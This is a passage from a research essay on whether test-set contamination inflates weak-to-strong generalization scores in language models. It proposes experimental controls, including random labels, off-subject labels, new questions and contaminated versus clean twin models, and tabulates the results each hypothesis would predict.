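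Finetuning on easy problems may not raise a model's score on hard ones above its zero-shot score, even when the labels are correct. Burns and colleagues also finetuned chess models on correctly labeled easy puzzles. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than without finetuning, or slightly worse. Their SGR on hard puzzles would be around zero or below, far below the 70% to 100% that Hase and colleagues found for question answering. Leaked answers to hard questions could help explain the contrast, but so could the difference between choosing a chess move and answering a science question.

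### Labels that carry no information

If weak labels only teach the student the format, labels that contain no information about the subject might work nearly as well. The random-reward experiments tested this in math, but random labels are a poor control for yes-or-no finetuning.

The mathematical model by Yao and colleagues helps explain why. In it, pretraining gives the student an axis that separates right answers from wrong ones, but only the weak labels determine which end of the axis means "right". A student that can separate the pairs with 72% accuracy will score 72% if it picks the correct end and 28% if it picks the other.

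A low score after training on coin-flip labels doesn't rule out recall, because those labels give the student no reason to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones. Among 13,000 coin-flip labels, the share that happens to be correct will typically be within about 0.4 points of 50%, above or below. Over many training runs, the student's average score would be close to 50%, even if it had memorized the whole test. Its initial weights for "0" and "1" may give it some initial preference, but training on coin flips pulls every prediction toward 0.5.

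Random labels can work in a prompt because words such as "positive" keep their usual meaning. In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave two models a few examples with random or correct labels. The table shows results with eight examples, scored by macro-F1, which weights every class equally.

| Model and tasks | No examples | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
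| Llama-3-8B, 17 ordinary tasks | 40.7 | 50.3 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 17 ordinary tasks | 36.1 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2 tasks with many classes | 21.4 | 3.7 | 26.5 |
| Mistral-7B, 2 tasks with many classes | 23.9 | 3.6 | 26.1 |

On the ordinary tasks, random labels gave 60% to 70% of the improvement that correct labels did. That share fell to 15% for Llama and 40% for Mistral with 16 examples, so it depends heavily on the setup. Random labels seriously hurt performance on the tasks with many classes, which makes sense because a random label is right half the time when there are two classes and almost never when there are 77.

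Liu and colleagues then had the models label more examples themselves, keep the ones they were most confident about, and use those as the next prompt. With eight examples on the ordinary tasks, this raised the scores to 63.2 for Llama and 62.4 for Mistral, above the scores with correct labels. The models could clearly do well without a teacher, but these tasks are public, so they may have memorized some of the answers.

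For weak-to-strong finetuning, a better control would be correct labels from another subject. A student could train on history questions, then take the science test. The history labels would teach it to answer yes or no, and that 1 means "right", without teaching it any science. If it scored as well as a student trained on weak science labels, those labels probably added little beyond the format. This control still can't distinguish recall from understanding, because the student can use both on the science test.

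### New questions

If PGR is lower on questions written after the student's pretraining ended than on questions published before then, and the two sets are otherwise equivalent, the likely cause is that the student saw the published questions during pretraining.

New questions are difficult to make equivalent to the original ones. They may be harder or cover different topics, and either can change PGR. For SciQ, researchers could ask the same kind of writers to work from the same kind of science textbooks, then check that people find the two sets equally hard. They can evaluate the same supervisor, student and ceiling on both sets without retraining, so any difference comes from the questions.

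Editing the old questions takes less work but is less reliable. A reworded question has the same answer as the original, so a student that memorized the answer could still recall it. Changing the numbers in a math problem avoids this because it changes the answer, but most science questions have no numbers to change.

The models must also be able to answer some of the new questions. Schaeffer and colleagues' most contaminated models scored near 100% on the original MATH problems, but no model scored above 0.04% on reworded problems, and none solved any problem with changed numbers. The uncontaminated models couldn't solve the modified problems either, so the test could hardly have detected a small improvement in mathematics. In a weak-to-strong experiment, PGR on new questions is meaningful only if the ceiling model clearly outperforms the supervisor on them.

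New questions also leave domain knowledge in place, so this control counts any advantage from it as generalization.

### Twin models with and without the test

The most direct test compares two student models pretrained on the same text, except that one was also pretrained on the test items. Researchers could run it without pretraining any models, because the public *HUBBLE* models come in such pairs. Wei and colleagues inserted items from HellaSwag and PIQA, which are both among the 2023 paper's 22 datasets. They also removed matching text from the original corpus, so the number of copies is known fairly exactly.

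The experiment could work as follows.

- **Supervisor:** the uncontaminated 1-billion-parameter model, finetuned on correct labels for half of the benchmark's ordinary training questions.
- **Students:** the contaminated and uncontaminated 8-billion-parameter models, both finetuned on the supervisor's labels for the other half.
- **Ceilings:** a copy of each 8-billion-parameter model, finetuned on correct labels for the questions the students train on.
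- **Test:** yes-or-no pairs made from the inserted and left-out items, grouped by whether the contaminated model saw them 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

Wei and colleagues chose the number of copies at random, so the groups should be about equally difficult. For items with k copies, the effect of exposure on PGR is

effect(k) = [PGR of contaminated twin − PGR of clean twin on items with k copies] − [the same difference on items with 0 copies]

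Comparing the twins on the same items removes any remaining difference in difficulty. Subtracting the result for zero copies removes any general advantage the contaminated twin has, such as practice with the benchmark's style.

The table shows what several hypotheses predict for the contaminated twin, using the accuracies from the earlier example. The supervisor always scores 0.60, and the clean twin has a PGR of 0.25 on every group.

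| Hypothesis | Student, many copies | Ceiling, many copies | PGR, many copies | PGR, no copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models don't use stored labels | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recall survives finetuning on weak labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weak labels erase recall, but correct labels don't | 0.65 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Seeing test items teaches the student the task in general | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

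Real results would probably fall between these extremes. Researchers should report the accuracies along with PGR, because different accuracies can produce the same PGR. They should also score both twins before finetuning. If the contaminated twin recalls answers at first but neither its student nor its ceiling recalls them afterwards, the final scores won't reveal that it had memorized them.

The effect may not grow steadily with the number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues found that finetuning on correct solutions to other problems helped lightly contaminated models and hurt heavily contaminated ones, so researchers need all six groups, not just the extremes. Finetuning with several random seeds would also help, since Magar and Schwartz found that the seed affects how much a model uses its stored labels.

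Changing the finetuning labels would show why recall survives or disappears. Labels with random errors, but the same overall accuracy as the weak labels, would show whether the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes matters. Labels from another subject would show whether learning the format is enough to make recall usable. If the confidence loss works partly by protecting recall, it should raise PGR more on items with many copies than on items with none. Researchers could also move some of the inserted items into the finetuning set to test whether recall survives better when the training questions have leaked too.

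The *HUBBLE* models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, so the larger model may not outperform the smaller one by enough for PGR to be reliable. In that case, the experiment would need a weaker supervisor. Wei and colleagues also used fewer items at the higher copy counts, where recall should have the largest effect, so PGR would be noisiest there.

Each of the main contaminated models also has items at every level of exposure. Schaeffer and colleagues instead pretrained a separate model for each number of copies. This gives tighter control but takes so much more compute that their largest model had only 344 million parameters.

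Even if two student models differed only in whether they had trained on the test items, comparing them would measure only the effect of seeing those items, because both models would have trained on the same textbooks and forum answers about the subject.
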